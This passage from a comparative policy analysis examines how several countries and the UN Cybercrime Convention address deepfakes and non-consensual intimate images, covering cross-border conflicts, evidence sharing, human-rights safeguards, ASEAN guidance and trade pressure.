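| Brazil | Content, plus AI services that make intimate images | A court, though a victim's notice is often enough | Platforms | Removal, with labels mainly in election campaigns |
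| Nigeria | Content | A court, or an agency under a weak code | The person who posts | Prosecution |
| Vietnam | Systems | Ministries | Toolmakers and businesses that use AI | Marks and labels |

### One company in five countries

A company that runs both an image generator and a feed where people post the results, as X does with Grok, would have to register in Indonesia, employ compliance staff in India and appoint a legal representative in Brazil. Brazil would also require it to refuse requests for intimate images of other people. Vietnam would require a machine-readable mark in every picture, while India would require a visible label and a permanent identifier and make the company ask users whether their posts are synthetic. The company would need moderators at all hours, because India and Brazil both allow only two hours to remove an intimate image.

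One country rarely requires what another forbids, so the company could meet most of these duties by following the strictest rule on each point.

The clearest conflict between national rules concerns disclosing a user's identity. India's rules let a platform tell a complainant who made an unlawful fake, while Brazil's Marco Civil generally requires a court order before a platform gives a user's records to a private person. If a woman in Delhi complains about a fake made by a man in São Paulo, the platform may break Brazilian law by naming him, but refusing would deny her the disclosure that India's rules allow. The Indian clause requires disclosure to follow "applicable law", so the platform can justify refusing if that includes foreign law.

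Worldwide removal orders also let a court in one country decide what people in others can see. In 2019 a Delhi High Court judge told Facebook, Google and Twitter to remove a video about the yoga guru Ramdev worldwide if it had been uploaded from India. Brazilians would lose access to the video without a Brazilian court reviewing it, although Brazilian law lets platforms leave alleged defamation up until a court rules.

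A company can avoid much of the conflict between national rules by offering a different product in each country. Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through global companies, argues that a rule spreads only when making separate versions would cost more than following the rule everywhere. Companies can easily vary advertiser checks, post blocking and prompt refusals by country, so her theory predicts that most deepfake rules will not spread abroad.

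### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Russia, which had proposed it, wanted a treaty against things like "extremism" but got a narrower one on crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Seventy-two signatories joined in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and many of their rivals. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. GI-TOC expected the 40 ratifications to come fairly quickly, but Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted only three on 4 December 2026, along with 96 signatories. The United States had not signed.

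Brazil, Nigeria, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Later entries in the database show that Indonesia signed on 24 September 2026 and India a day later. Singapore and Kenya had not signed by the end of that month. Of these ten countries, only Vietnam has ratified the convention.

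#### Intimate images

The UN cybercrime convention is the first international treaty to make sharing intimate images without consent an offence, according to Biometric Update's *UN’s first cybercrime convention sparks concern over data requests*. Article 16 covers a sexual "visual recording" of an adult that was "private at the time of the recording" (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025), which fits leaked recordings much better than deepfakes.

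Sharma argues in *When It's Not You, But Your Face* that synthetic images fall outside the article because a fake nude doesn't record a real event. She is probably right. A prosecutor could stress that the recording may be "made by any means", but would still have to explain which private moment the picture recorded. Sharma goes too far in saying that such images also fall outside India's cybercrime offences, because the obscenity section covers them. The article also doesn't cover making an image without sharing it, and it lets countries require an intent to cause harm, which would help a classmate who says he was joking.

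Countries can go further in their own law, but the treaty doesn't require them to. Its forgery article doesn't fill the gap, because it copies the words "for legal purposes" from the Budapest Convention.

Other articles suit generative AI better. The article on child sexual abuse covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" a child, so it includes an AI-altered photograph of a real girl. The fraud article covers deceiving someone about the facts through a computer system to gain money, which fits the cloned voice note to the mother almost exactly.

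#### Evidence from abroad

Police who investigate a fake nude usually need records from a foreign company. Article 40 requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of the treaty's own offences and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must also keep a contact point available 24 hours a day.

If Article 16 doesn't cover fakes, whether a case qualifies under the UN treaty depends on the maximum sentences in national law, which legislators set for other reasons. Indonesia's pornography offence qualifies, with a ten-year maximum. India's basic obscenity offence does not, because it allows only three years on a first conviction, but the five-year version for images of a sexual act does. Brazil's offences of sexual montage and psychological violence do not qualify, and neither does Nigeria's offence of sending pornographic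 messages. The UN treaty would therefore do very little for a student targeted in Lagos. Her police would do better to use the older Budapest Convention, which Nigeria has joined and which has no such threshold for electronic evidence. The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in June 2026, up from 76 on an older list, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The UN treaty would add most for countries like India and Indonesia, which never joined the Budapest Convention.

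It would still bind only its members. The undressing site, for example, has company papers in England and Belize. Britain has signed, but Belize had not by the end of September.

#### The human-rights objections

Critics fear that governments will use the same powers against dissent. Each member must give its police powers to search devices and collect data, and most of those powers must extend to electronic evidence of any criminal offence, which in Indonesia includes insulting the president.

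The four-year sentence threshold for foreign help in gathering evidence protects some critics but not others. Nigeria couldn't request this help against reporters charged under the false-message clause, which carries up to three years in prison. Indonesia could request it in a case like the Bandung student's, because Article 35 carries up to twelve years.

The treaty does contain safeguards. Article 6 rules out using it to suppress free expression, and a country may refuse another country's request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. It may also refuse when the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) recounts how Iran forced votes during the negotiations to delete some of the human-rights provisions and lost. But inside each country, protections such as review by a judge depend on domestic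 law and apply only "as appropriate". The safeguards are therefore weakest when a government investigates its own citizens, because no foreign official is in a position to refuse.

Governments ended talks in January 2026 without agreeing on the role of non-governmental groups in monitoring the UN Cybercrime Convention, and some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Such a restriction would leave human-rights groups with little to contribute when their concerns are about a particular country.

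Some governments want to add offences through a protocol to the convention, and the UN will hold a meeting on the protocol in January 2027. China would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft goes much further and includes offences on extremism and historical content. Brazil has raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children. The European Union, Norway and New Zealand urge restraint, and Britain wants proof of a gap that neither the convention nor existing treaties cover.

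An offence covering fake nudes of adults would probably pass Britain's test. China's offence would fail it and do a lot of damage, because it resembles the false-message crimes that courts in India and West Africa have already rejected. China's draft does have one good idea, which is to make payment and advertising companies liable if they knew, or should have known, that they were serving criminals. Campaigners against undressing apps want almost the same thing. Brazil risks getting its offence only as part of a package with the others.

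### ASEAN's guides and borrowed rules

Six of the ten countries belong to ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which usually works by consensus. Its first AI guide, ASEAN (2024), recommended a regional working group and a follow-up on generative AI. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) describes that guide more as voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI than as a playbook for governments.

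The follow-up, ASEAN (2025), names deepfakes and impersonation among six risks and devotes one of its nine policy areas to provenance. It sensibly advises that watermarks and signed metadata help but can sometimes be altered or removed, so governments need enforcement as well. The guide asks ASEAN to build a collection of examples and encourage members to share good practice. Its chapter on accountability makes no recommendations to national governments. *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025) says members adopt the guide voluntarily, as a starting point for alignment.

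National approaches to generative AI harms have not aligned. When Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, each negotiated with the company separately. A joint demand might have produced a single public commitment that outsiders could check.

ASEAN has kept building institutions since. Its AI Safety Network will have a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Its AI working group's partners include the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google (IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*). A document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications links the 2025 guide to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

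ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Ariffin (2026), in *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement*, calls it the region's first legally binding agreement of its kind. It sets common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, though countries will move at different speeds (Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Because it is a trade agreement, it is unlikely to do much about fake nudes, and it could even make regulation harder. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *ASEAN member states conclude negotiations on landmark Digital Economy Framework Agreement* mentions protection for source code, and similar clauses in other trade deals stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of doing business. Whether a regulator could still inspect an image generator would depend on the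 exceptions.

Countries also copy each other's legal wording, as they did with the British telephone offence, but they have not clearly done so on election deepfakes, despite plenty of contact. In July 2026 Brazil's electoral court attended an AI forum organised by the Indian Election Commission, and the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *TSE debate impacto da IA e combate a deepfakes* (2026) reports an exchange of good practice. The same month, Justice Dias Toffoli presented Brazil's strict rules at a seminar in the Dominican Republic (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *TSE defende integridade do voto e regras rígidas para IA* (2026)). Brazil still bans realistic deepfakes in campaigns, while India's commission asks parties to label AI content.

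### Trade pressure, lobbying and China's organisation

In July 2025 US President Donald Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and what he called secret and unlawful censorship orders to American social media companies. Six days later the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The investigation covered digital trade, among other subjects, and the Trade Representative objected to Brazil penalising American platforms that refused to censor political speech.

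Brazil went ahead with its platform rules. Lula signed the Digital ECA two months later and the two platform decrees in May 2026. But the tariff was about Bolsonaro at least as much as about platforms, so Brazil's response is a poor guide to how it would react to pressure over digital rules alone.

Indonesia agreed in July 2025 to give American companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States. Malaysia signed an agreement in October 2025 that barred it from making American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. Neither promise mentions deepfakes, and Malaysia blocked Grok, an American product, less than three months after signing. Trade pressure may have more effect before rules are published, when a ministry can drop them quietly and outsiders rarely find out.

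In June, Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that American technology companies were pressing Indonesia over its two draft presidential regulations. The drafts set out broad principles and aim to attract investment. Companies tend to like broad principles, but a government that wants data centres has its own reasons to write them, so the drafts alone don't show whether the lobbying worked.

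In July 2025 China proposed a different forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and pitched it largely to developing countries. Indonesia seems interested, since CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), a July report on the same draft regulations, lists the organisation among its keywords, though this doesn't show that Indonesia has joined. For deepfakes, China's UN proposal matters more for now because it contains an actual offence.

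### Experiments and leverage

One view holds that different rules are useful because countries can try things and learn from each other. India and Brazil come close to a proper experiment because they have the same deadline for removing intimate images, but only Brazil makes platforms block new uploads after a victim complains. Comparing how often the images reappear in each country would show whether Brazil's extra duty is worth copying, but neither government publishes the numbers. ITS Rio, a private institute, produced a rare before-and-after comparison by testing chatbots before and after Brazil's election rule.

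On the same view, big markets can make companies change. Size helps, but a credible threat seems to help more. The Philippines obtained more from xAI than India did, with far fewer people, and Taiwan got Meta to change with a population of about 23 million.

Changing a product for users worldwide is the hardest test of these countries' influence, and the best example did not involve deepfakes. In 2018, false rumours on WhatsApp led to mob killings in India, and the government demanded action. WhatsApp then limited Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and in January 2019 it extended the limit worldwide. The change followed official pressure rather than a binding rule.

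Grok is a weaker example of one country's rules changing a company's conduct worldwide. Indonesia's block may have contributed to X's worldwide limit on bikini pictures in January 2026, but Britain and India were also pressing the company. X promised to restrict its image tool only in places where the law forbids using AI to undress people in images, which is the country-by-country approach that Bradford's theory predicts.

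India's labelling rules and Vietnam's AI law do not seem to have had a similar effect. Google and OpenAI were already marking AI images before either country required it. Most of the new rules are less than a year old, so this could change.

### Small markets and censorship

The opposite view is that a patchwork of national rules leaves small countries without protection and gives governments an excuse to censor. Nepal is the clearest example of both. In September 2025 its government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, for missing a deadline to register. The companies had largely ignored a small market's rule, and the block cut off most of the country's online conversation. Protests followed, police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned.

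Small states have the most to gain from common standards, because companies can ignore a rule in Nepal more easily than the same rule in 40 countries. This is a good argument for agreeing on narrow measures, such as a consent-based offence for fake sexual images, or a single provenance format that Nepal's regulators could rely on without writing their own.

The argument for common rules is much weaker for false information. Because section 66A was purely Indian law, India's Supreme Court could strike it down without waiting for other countries. If China's offence became part of a treaty, a court that struck down the national version would put its country in breach of international law, and the government could defend the offence by citing its treaty obligation.
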